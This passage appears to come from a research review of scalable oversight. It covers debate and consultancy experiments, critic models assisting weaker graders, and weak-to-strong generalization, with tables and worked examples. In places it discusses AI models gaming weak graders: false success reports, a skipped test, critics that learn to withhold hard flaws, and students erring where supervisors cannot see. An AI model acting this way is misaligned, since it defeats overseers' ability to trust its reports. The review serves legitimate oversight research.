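Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with nine tasks and 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated before graders that ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the grader could not read. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, with nothing hidden from the grader. The ninth used questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only grader that could read images, so the grader and the debaters had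 equal ability in this task.

Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with a grader answering alone, the results depended on what was hidden:

- On the article tasks, graders did better with debate than when they answered without the article, but worse than when they could read it.
- On the other tasks, graders weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate.

The small gains also required a grader that was not too weak.

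Consultancy is a weak baseline in this design. Half of all consultants argue for the wrong answer, so a grader that believes every consultant scores 50%. If that grader would score 70% both alone and with debate, debate beats consultancy by 20 points without improving the grader's accuracy over answering alone. When no evidence is hidden, it is therefore more informative to compare debate with the grader answering alone.

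Kenton and colleagues also tested what happens when the model argues for the answer it prefers, as a policy normally does in training. In consultancy, graders were equally convinced whether the model had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In the earlier notation, f and t were about equal, so no partial credit would make honesty the better strategy. When an opponent argued for the other answer, graders accepted right choices slightly less often and wrong ones much less often. Debate may therefore improve the reward even where it adds little to the grader's overall accuracy.

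Kenton and colleagues offer another reason for caution about the mixed results. Developers train and evaluate models mainly on direct questions, so the models may be unfamiliar with weighing a debate. Some graders may have been able to understand the arguments without having learned how to use them in a verdict. Practice at judging debates might help such graders even if their general ability stayed the same.

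A small study posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in 2024 conflicts with what Khan and colleagues found for Claude 2. Charlie George, Justin Reppert and Andreas Stuhlmüller reported that GPT-3.5 graders could supervise GPT-4o debaters on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Arnesen and colleagues describe this as preliminary evidence that debate can work outside reading comprehension. However, a stronger model may have learned relevant facts that the grader did not, and a debater can pass those facts on just as it can quote a story. The result therefore does not show that GPT-3.5 could follow reasoning that had previously been beyond it.

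### Human and model graders in 2026

The same difficulty arises in a larger and more recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which used no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. The study appeared in October 2026 as an extended version of a paper accepted at NeurIPS.

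In one question, participants had to decide whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded exploratory research and then gave up. Ninety-two people chose an answer, read a three-round debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Nineteen switched from wrong to right, and four from right to wrong. Among 80 people in consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

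The debate group's improvement is encouraging, but its final accuracy was still low, at 57.6%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group and finished only nine points above it. Most of the gain came from people who began with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the wrong answer after the debate.

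Carro and colleagues also tested language models as graders. The table shows the proprietary models and the open model that changed most. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect.

| Grader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
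| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by a slightly larger amount, but the change narrowly missed the .05 threshold for significance. Neither result is strong, because each amounts to 11 or 12 verdicts out of nearly 200, and those verdicts covered only 100 questions, since each grader read every debate in two orders. Gemma's drop is harder to attribute to chance. Its accuracy fell from almost three-quarters to about half after it read the arguments.

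The paper's title is therefore true of changes in accuracy but not of final accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 was still right 79% of the time after debate, compared with 58% for the human graders. A developer who wanted the most accurate verdicts on these questions would choose almost any of the proprietary models, and would use most of them without a debate.

The models had less to gain because they often knew the answers already. Most people were unfamiliar with the topics, but the models' training data probably included the relevant facts. To create more disagreement, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate then raised accuracy from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed near 51%. But the instructions also told the models to respond from the assigned perspective and to revise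 it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the instruction to respond from that perspective rather than failing to understand the debate.

The measure of capability is another weakness. Carro and colleagues called the graders weaker because Claude Opus 4.5 ranked above them on general benchmarks, but acknowledged that its lead over the proprietary models was narrow. They did not report how accurately the debater itself could answer the questions. Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time before any debate, so the debater may have had little to add. Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the grader at telling right answers from wrong ones.

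The questions also involved little reasoning. They asked which of two short statements was true, and Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having experts check them. The human graders mostly lacked facts. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. A grader who learned this from the transcript could reject the claim that supersonic passenger flight had never become practical. The experimenters had hidden nothing, but the debate gave the graders information they lacked, much as a quotation from a story does.

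Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information a grader lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. They also consider whether debate works best when the difference in ability is moderate, since small open models may be unable to evaluate the arguments and strong ones may have nothing to learn. This would fit the results of Kenton and colleagues, but neither study varied ability while keeping the grader's knowledge fixed.

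### Is hidden evidence a fair substitute for expertise?

Khan and colleagues give practical reasons for hiding the passage from the grader. A grader that cannot read the story has to use the debate, which it might ignore if it could answer alone. Hiding the passage also lets experimenters use their most capable model as the grader, which makes differences between protocols easier to detect. And a long story provides enough material to argue for a wrong answer, so debaters concede less often.

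Another, more substantive defence of hiding the passage is that it imitates a real part of the gap between a policy and its grader. Experts often know things that other people don't. Even a grader with the complete trajectory lacks the policy's training examples, so it resembles the reader without the story.

Hidden evidence imitates a capability gap least well when the grader has to check a claim. Software can confirm that a debater's quote appears in the story, but a policy cannot quote the many training examples that shaped its judgement. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge may be hard to cite or verify. They also expect debate to fail if the grader has no verified evidence, because the debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent its own consistent story.

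Kenton and colleagues object that future models will probably exceed people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in access to facts. The hidden-passage results support this objection. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so interpreting the text was not its main problem. Those debates tested whether two opposed experts could select a few hundred words to partly replace a document the grader could understand. They did not test whether the experts could explain something the grader would not understand even after reading the whole document.

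In the payment example, an opponent could quote the skipped test to a grader that sees only the final message. The grader can understand that line, so the QuALITY results give some reason to expect debate to work. In the locking example, the grader already has the full log, so a quotation gives it no new information, and it has to assess the opponent's explanation against the agent's reply. Success at choosing quotations from a story is little evidence that debate will work in this case.

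A grader that has the log but reads it badly falls between these cases. Gemini 3 Flash missed 12 safety violations in transcripts that contained them. If it overlooked the forbidden action among many tool calls, a quotation could correct the mistake, as it does when a story is hidden. Hidden-passage results probably transfer best to such oversights, because a line that the grader overlooks affects its verdict in the same way as a line it never received. If the grader noticed the action but excused it, the opponent would have to argue against the excuse.

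An experiment could separate these contributions by giving a grader the story and comparing its accuracy with and without a debate. Kenton and colleagues tested graders with only the debate and with only the story, but not with both. On QuALITY, a strong grader that has the story already scores close to the maximum. Long agent logs would be a better test, because graders make more mistakes on them even when they can see the whole log.

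## Critics that point out errors to a weaker grader

A grader with the full log of the payment fix can miss the locking error because it never compares the two relevant lines. A critic is a model that reads the same work and tells the grader what is wrong with it. Here, it might write that the code releases the lock before the database commits, and that the grader should check what a second request would read between those two steps. The grader already had both lines, so the critique can add only usable information, by identifying where to look and what to check.

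Researchers first tried this with people as the graders. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The models could often detect that an answer was bad but not state what was wrong with it. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to code. Their critics helped people find bugs in programs written by models, but also reported some bugs that did not exist.

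### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues replaced the person with a weaker model as the grader and asked whether critiques made the grader's verdicts a better source of reward. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, answers a problem. A second copy, the critic, reads the answer and agrees or disagrees with it. The grader sees the problem and the answer in every condition, so the experimenters hide nothing from it.

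The baseline is a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own answer and nobody replies. It is fairer than ordinary consultancy because the proposer is never told to defend a wrong answer. Full debate adds the critic's opening and a round of replies. There are also two shorter versions, one that gives the grader only the answer and one that adds just the critic's opening.

The experiment used two benchmarks that a program can score, with 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, which have hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell is correct.

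The gain in the table is the difference in macro-F1 between full debate and consultancy. Macro-F1 is the average of the grader's F1 scores on right and wrong answers.

| Task | Proposer and critic (solve rate) | Grader (solve rate) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 points |
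| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The gains on the puzzles are imprecise, with 95% intervals from about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Opus. The last two results make a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points unlikely, but they do not prove that debate had no effect.

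Extra computation does not explain the largest code gain. Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen3.5-35B grader two independent consultants instead of one, and its score rose by only 2.1 points, which could be chance. With Qwen3-4B as the grader, a second consultant lowered the score by 5.6 points.

The grader's instructions explain part of the gain from debate. The main prompt told the grader to distrust the proposer's defence and to build its own test of the answer. When Elasky and colleagues removed these passages for Qwen3.5-35B, its consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its debate score barely changed. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, so about half of the original gain came from the prompt lowering the consultancy score. They did not repeat this test on the puzzles.

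### Which errors the critic prevents

Most of the improvement came from graders accepting fewer wrong answers. The table shows the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer for the three graders that improved.

| Grader | Answer only | With the proposer's defence | With the critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.3% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
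| Opus 4.5 | 16.0% | 27.7% | 19.2% | 18.5% |

The share of verdicts that accept a wrong answer falls by 7.3 to 10.0 points from consultancy to full debate. The proposer's defence had persuaded Opus 4.5 to accept many more wrong answers than it did when it read only the answer, and the critic reversed most of that increase. Full debate also reduced the share of Opus 4.5's verdicts that rejected a right answer, from 21.0% when it read only the answer to 0.8%.

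Because these are shares of all verdicts, they understate how often the grader accepts a wrong answer. About 26% of the Qwen proposer's answers were wrong, so the grader accepted roughly 61% of the wrong answers in consultancy and 33% in debate. It accepted about 95% of the right ones in both. In the notation for honest reward, f falls from 0.61 to 0.33 and t stays at 0.95. With R = 1, a partial credit for admitting failure would have to exceed 0.61 without the critic and 0.33 with it. The critic makes honest reporting easier to reward, but with a credit of 0.2, a false claim would still have a higher expected reward than admitting failure.

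Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening. For the three graders that improved, verdicts after the opening matched those after the full debate in 94–99% of cases, and the scores did not differ measurably. The replies influenced Qwen3-4B more, changing 104 of its verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but its macro-F1 did not improve.

A single critique is also cheaper than a full debate. Elasky and colleagues estimate that, once the proposer's answer was available, the Opus pairing cost $0.76 per puzzle with one critique and $1.55 with a full debate. They did not train any model on these verdicts, so replies could still help during training.

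### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better than the grader at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the grader must check the critic's claims rather than summarise them as testimony.

The first condition is easiest to see in the percentage of correct verdicts, which follows from the paper's error counts.

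| Grader | Critic's own verdict | Grader, answer only | Grader, with the critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 76% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 78% | 63% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 75% | 77% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the grader, and the grader's accuracy rose to about the critic's level. In the other two, the critic could do little or nothing to improve the grader. The gpt-oss critic was slightly less accurate than its grader, although it was a much larger model and solved more of the problems. All the critics were better at judging answers than at producing them, so having that advantage does not predict which pairings will gain.

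For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the graders' correct verdicts and note whether the grader had done any checking itself, such as tracing the code on an input. When they saw the critic's opening, the three graders that gained did their own checking in 97–100% of the sampled verdicts. The gpt-oss grader checked 67% of the time when it had only the answer and 16% when it also had the critic's opening. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61% to 25%. No person verified these labels, but the drops are much larger than the sampling error.

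Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show that each is necessary. A grader that copied a much better critic without checking anything would also have become more accurate and reached about the critic's level, as the graders in those three pairings did. Testing the conditions separately would require a pairing of a clearly better critic with a grader that does not check. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis that fits five pairings, not an established law.

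### A copied square in a puzzle

One ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows what checking can add. In each of its five training examples, a small grid becomes a 20 × 20 grid that contains the small one somewhere inside it. For the 10 × 10 test input, Opus 4.6 predicted an output with 165 of the 400 cells wrong. The input appeared twice in that output, at the top left and bottom right.

In consultancy, Opus 4.5 accepted the prediction. The proposer had described the output as four quadrants, each a copy or a mirror image of the input. The grader confirmed that the quadrants matched this description but did not check whether the training examples did.

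In the debate, the critic noticed the copy at the bottom right, and that the third training example, whose input was the same size, has no copy there. But it dropped the objection because another example does have its input there, and it officially agreed with the prediction.

The grader took up the objection the critic had dropped. It compared the bottom-right quarter of the prediction with the test input and found that they matched. It then went back to the training examples, where the input appears only at the top left in the third and only at the bottom right in the fifth. The grader concluded that no example contains its input twice and rejected both the prediction and the critic's agreement.

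Neither model had worked out the puzzle's rule. Comparing two 10 × 10 squares takes far less ability than finding the rule, and the grader had the squares in consultancy too. The check was not a proof, since a pattern in five examples might not hold in a sixth, and the grader put its confidence at 70%.

In a similar programming case, the task was to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or report that no such tree exists. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below n. The critic had officially agreed with the program. In its reasoning, it then worked out that two nodes always give a total of 3, so the program should reject a total of 2. It set this aside because its instructions were not to change its position. The grader tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw the program wrongly answer "yes", and rejected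 the program.

Elasky and colleagues present both cases as successes for critique, and the grader reached the right verdict each time. But both critics voted for the wrong answer. They had noticed something relevant and failed to press it, much like the models that could detect flaws without stating them. A protocol that passed on only the critic's vote would have lost what the critic had noticed, and a rule against changing position probably makes this loss more common.

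### Invented flaws and missed ones

Critics missed real flaws more often than they invented them. The Opus critic agreed with about half of the wrong puzzle answers, and the Gemini and larger Qwen critics agreed with about a quarter of the wrong answers they saw. A critic's agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

Critics invented flaws in correct answers in 0.8–1.7% of cases on the puzzles and 3.0–10.7% on code. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false trace of a program can easily seem plausible to a grader that cannot run the program, whereas several worked examples would expose a false puzzle rule. In one case, a critic simulated a correct program but skipped a line that lowers a counter at the end of each step, and got the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same trace.

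A false reason can do harm even when the critic's vote is right. In a debate between gpt-oss models, the critic correctly rejected a program that failed the hidden tests, but its stated reason, that the program printed 4 × n, was false. The program rounded n up to a power of two before multiplying and handled n = 0 separately. The grader identified the misreading, dismissed the objection and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Elasky and colleagues describe this as a grader ignoring a correct counterexample, but the full transcript shows that the counterexample was wrong.

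The grader's own check in that case was also poor. It tested the program on n = 10, for which the problem statement gives no answer, and took the expected output from the formula it was supposed to be testing, so it could not have found an error. Since the objection had failed too, the grader confidently passed the wrong program.

Graders also invented flaws. In another debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly defended a program, but Qwen3.5-35B rejected it for a supposed bug that the previous line of code already prevented. The main prompt's requirement for an independent counterexample may have encouraged this.

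### When a little checking makes things worse

A small experiment posted on an online forum found that giving a grader a few chances to check claims could be worse than giving it none. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three fictional worlds, with one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The debaters could read descriptions of the worlds, but the grader could not. It could ask a third copy of the model whether the text supported a particular statement, and that copy answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

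| Grader | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With 20 questions, the larger grader made no mistakes in 39 debates. The increases for the smaller grader are less certain, and some could be due to chance.

The errors had two main causes. In about 60% of the larger grader's new errors, the grader queried a true or nearly true statement from the honest debater, and the third model wrongly returned "no". In one case, the grader queried whether the text stated that an institution had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether the institution had disputed the penalty, so the third model should have returned "not addressed" instead of "no". In about 80% of the smaller grader's new errors, the grader confirmed a true but irrelevant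 statement from the dishonest debater and then accepted the rest of that debater's argument.

This grader lacked the text, so the setup differs from a critique of visible work, and a more accurate third model would have prevented many of the errors. But the second cause could arise even with a complete log. An agent's defence of the payment fix may contain ten statements that the grader can verify and one about lock timing that it cannot. If the grader checks three of the easy ones and accepts the rest, those checks make a false report more convincing without testing it, since a check is useful only if its result would differ if the answer were wrong.

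### How much ability the grader must keep

A grader evidently does not need to be able to solve a problem to judge answers to it. Gemini 3 Flash solved 13% of the puzzles but judged 91% of the answers correctly with the critic's help. The gpt-oss grader solved 59% of its programming problems but mostly stopped checking when given a critique. The tasks differ, so the solve rates are not directly comparable, but the results make a simple rule based on solve rate look doubtful.

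In their summary of the experiment, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal propose a threshold instead: debate helped once the grader was capable enough. The results on programming problems fit this, since of the three graders, only the one with the highest solve rate gained from debate. But the graders also came from different model families and had critics of different quality. Measuring a threshold would require holding the critic fixed while making the grader gradually weaker, which no part of the experiment did.

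Elasky and colleagues tested a stronger grader with the same critic. They replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, the model already serving as proposer and critic, and had it judge the same transcripts.

| What the grader read | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With the critique, the smaller grader did as well as the larger one, and better than the larger one did without it. Here a critique could substitute for a more capable grader. The critique helped much less when the grader was already strong, and the gain from full debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. With the simpler prompt as well, that gain fell to 1.9 points, which could be chance.

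The added ability comes from the larger model that acts as the critic. A developer who can run that model could instead use its vote as the verdict, which would have been about as accurate on these problems. Keeping the smaller grader makes sense if the developer trusts it more than the critic, for instance because the critic is a copy of the policy. But the smaller grader protects against an untrustworthy critic only if it can reject bad critiques, so it must be able to test the specific claim a critique makes.

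### Who grades the critic

In this protocol the weak grader gives two verdicts, one on the answer and one on the critic's stance. The critic succeeds if the grader considers its stance correct. The experiment did not train any model on these verdicts, so this criterion did not influence how the critics behaved. When a developer trains critics by reinforcement learning, the second verdict becomes a reward with the same weakness as the first.

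In an invented example, the proposer's answer is wrong, and the critic has detected a flaw that is hard to explain. If the critic agrees with the answer, the grader accepts it 70% of the time, and the proposer and critic then each receive a reward of 1. If the critic objects, the grader sides with it only 50% of the time, and the critic then receives a reward of 1. The critic's average reward is 0.7 for agreeing and 0.5 for objecting, so training would teach it not to report the flaws that the grader finds hardest to understand. Requiring the critic always to object would remove this incentive, but would also make it object to correct answers.

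A developer can avoid relying on the grader by scoring critics on problems with known answers. Elasky and colleagues recommend at least auditing critics this way before using critiques as a source of reward. In the audit, the developer labels a small sample of the intended tasks, compares the critic's accuracy with that of the grader alone, and reads some transcripts to see whether the grader tests the critic's claims. The audit would have to be repeated as training changes the policy's answers.

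Known answers can also be wrong. Before this experiment, Elasky and Nakasako had run debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks with tests. Graders appeared to accept 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Much of the problem was in the tasks and their tests. One task asked for every date from the start date through the end date, which gives ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the grader accepted them, and the benchmark recorded an error. A later review, largely by language models, flagged problems in 646 of the tasks. Scoring a critic against such tests would penalize it for accepting correct programs and reward it for inventing flaws in them.

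## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

Debate and critique are meant to make a weak grader's verdicts more accurate. Another line of research accepts the flawed verdicts and measures how much a stronger model can learn from them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) started this line at OpenAI. It used small language models to stand in for human supervisors, and large ones to stand in for future models that outperform people.

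"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" first trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on half of a dataset with correct labels. The supervisor then labelled the other half, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels. The performance ceiling is that of a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels. The supervisor and the student read the same inputs, so they have equal information about each case and differ only in ability, including whatever the larger model learned in its earlier training.

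The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the distance to the ceiling the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one experiment, AlexNet, an early image classifier, labeled images to train a newer vision model. AlexNet classified 56.6% of images correctly, the student 60.7%, and the same model trained on correct labels 63.7%. The PGR is (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6), or about 58%. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a more accurate student. A stronger student reached 64.2%, but its PGR was only about 42% because the same model reached 74.9% with correct labels.

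### Results on three kinds of task

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest.

| Task | What the student predicts | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | A yes-or-no label, such as whether an answer is correct | Above 20% even for very large gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students |
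| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the gap was small |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chat replies a person preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks but less on chess. Some strong chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. PGR can hide this harm because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with what the student could already do.

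Reward modelling is the task closest to grading, since a reward model is a grader that predicts human preferences. A PGR of 10% is a small gain, because if the supervisor were right 65% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, the student would be right 66.5% of the time.

Burns and colleagues left open why reward modelling did so much worse than the language benchmarks, but one of their experiments may partly explain it. They first trained the models to predict the text of good and bad chat replies, without showing them which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, perhaps because the models became better at representing how replies differ. However, people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the models may have learned some of the missing ability from the text itself.

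### What the student already knows

The usual explanation for weak-to-strong generalization is that a strong pretrained model already represents the task well, so the weak supervisor's labels only need to bring out what it has learned, not teach it the task. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this assumption. For example, a model trained on a lot of code may already represent whether a program meets its specification. Labels that are right 70% of the time could then be enough to indicate that this is the property to report.

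Burns and colleagues found some support for this by training linear probes on the strong model's activations. Probes trained with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks, compared with 82% for training the whole model on correct labels. When the model had first been trained on the weak supervisor's labels, probes trained the same way reached 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations.

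The image experiment addresses the concern that a language model may have seen many of the benchmark questions, or similar ones, in its earlier training, which would make its knowledge unusually easy to bring out. The vision students had learned from unlabeled images, yet they outperformed AlexNet.

If the student often knows better than its supervisor, training can let it disagree. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss, which replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture:

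target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict,

where the student's verdict is rounded to 0 or 1. For example, suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, the student's verdict is "correct", and α is 0.75, the value used for the largest students. The target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training now reinforces the student's view. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

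The method slightly reduced performance for smaller students. It also reinforces the student's confident mistakes, so it depends on the student being right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. The version in the experiments rounded the student's verdicts so that half were positive, which required knowing the proportion of positive labels. That is practical for yes-or-no questions but not for open-ended work.

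### Which errors the student copies

A student can learn to ignore random labeling errors because they have no pattern. Suppose the training data include 1,000 programs with the locking error from the payment example. If the supervisor mislabels a random 20% of them, the other 800 labels still train the student to reject such programs. If the supervisor accepts all 1,000 because it cannot follow the timing argument, every label trains the student to accept the error.

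Burns and colleagues tested this contrast on science questions. They used linear probes and gave the supervisor only some of the student's internal features, so the student could reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes. The student improved little on its supervisor. When they replaced the labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the first supervisor's labels, the student removed those errors but kept the systematic ones, ending up close to that supervisor's original accuracy.

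In an extreme version, they added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, for instance "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could match every label by repeating that verdict. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from around 80% to about 5% with it. A student therefore gains little from its greater ability if copying the supervisor is easier than doing the task.

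The students in the main experiments also copied some mistakes. Their agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some errors. When the gap in ability was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the labels more closely. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses this effect in a simplified network. If training stops early enough, the student learns the parts of the supervisor's predictions that are no more complex than the true answer and hardly learns the rest.

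Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. But Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when people are the supervisors. Models train on large amounts of human writing, so future models may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes.

A supervisor may also be reliable on easy cases and unreliable on hard ones. To isolate this problem, Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest they did no better than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on questions of all difficulties, so how well training on easy examples carries over to hard ones depends on the task.

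### When the student can beat its supervisor

Theorists have since tried to predict when a student will improve on its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews several results, including one that guarantees a gain, under certain conditions, when the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. Others relate the gain to misfit, which is how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's labels after training. A student that reproduces every label has no misfit and cannot be more accurate than its supervisor.

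Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version for a simple kind of student, a linear model trained with squared error. They divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part that it cannot represent and filters out. If A is the error the student would make even with correct labels, then

supervisor's error = inherited error + filtered error,

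student's error = A + inherited error.

The student does better than its supervisor only if the filtered error is larger than A. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The worlds differ only in whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error. A developer who chooses a supervisor by accuracy alone can therefore choose the wrong one.

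Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data may not be enough to predict whether training on weak labels will help. They construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, but the correct answers differ. Learning from the first supervisor reduces the error by 3 in one world and increases it by 1 in the other. Without any correct labels, no procedure for predicting whether training will help can beat a coin toss in both worlds. A limited number of correct labels can be enough to tell. These results cover a linear layer trained on top of a fixed model, but not full fine-tuning, which produced most of the language-model results.

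In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove a relation between gain and misfit under weaker assumptions. They also find that a gain is more likely when the student approximates the supervisor's "posterior mean", roughly an average over the supervisors that could have produced the labels. Such an average would remove errors peculiar to one supervisor but keep errors they all share. For the loss language models normally use, their analysis suggests that more confident student predictions can help, which may partly explain the success of the confidence loss.

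### Mistakes in the supervisor's blind spots

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor overall and still make most of its new mistakes where the supervisor would miss them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Super(ficial)-alignment* by giving students a second goal. Weak supervisors, such as versions of GPT-2, labelled which of two replies was more harmless. One student trained only on these labels, while another also trained on examples of helpful replies or received an extra reward for favouring harmful ones.

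The second goal made some previously correct predictions wrong. Yang and colleagues measured the share of these new mistakes that occurred in cases the strong model knew and the weak one did not, and called it the deception score. They counted a model as knowing a case if, when trained on correct labels, it gave the right answer at least 75% probability. The deception score was around 0.2 or higher in all the reward-modelling experiments, and above 0.5 in some. It increased with the gap in ability between the two models, and did so faster than the share of all cases that only the strong model knew, so the growing number of such cases does not fully explain the trend.

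Yang and colleagues suggest that the student detects where its supervisor lacks knowledge and sacrifices accuracy there. A simpler possible explanation is that when the supervisor has low confidence, its label may be close to 50%. Such a label pulls the student only weakly towards the right answer, so a second goal can easily change the prediction. The same pattern appeared when the supervisor gave only its choice, without a probability, but low-confidence choices are also more likely to be wrong. Restricting training to correct, confident labels did not solve the problem. This is consistent with the simpler explanation, because the student then receives no labels for the cases that are difficult for its supervisor.

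The supervisor is unlikely to notice these mistakes, whether or not the student intends to deceive it. Inserting a model of intermediate ability between the supervisor and the student reduced the deception score but did not eliminate the problem. Burns and colleagues had found that such intermediate steps improved PGR on chess, helped only slightly on the language benchmarks, and did not help with reward modelling.

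### Better labels and automated research

Helping the weak supervisor before it labels anything can reduce systematic errors. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) does this with debate. The weak model reads the final arguments of a debate about a proposed answer to a science question, then labels the answer. The strong student trains on these labels and can correct some of the errors that remain after the debate. But if the weak model still tends to err in favour of a particular style of persuasive argument, the student may learn that pattern too.

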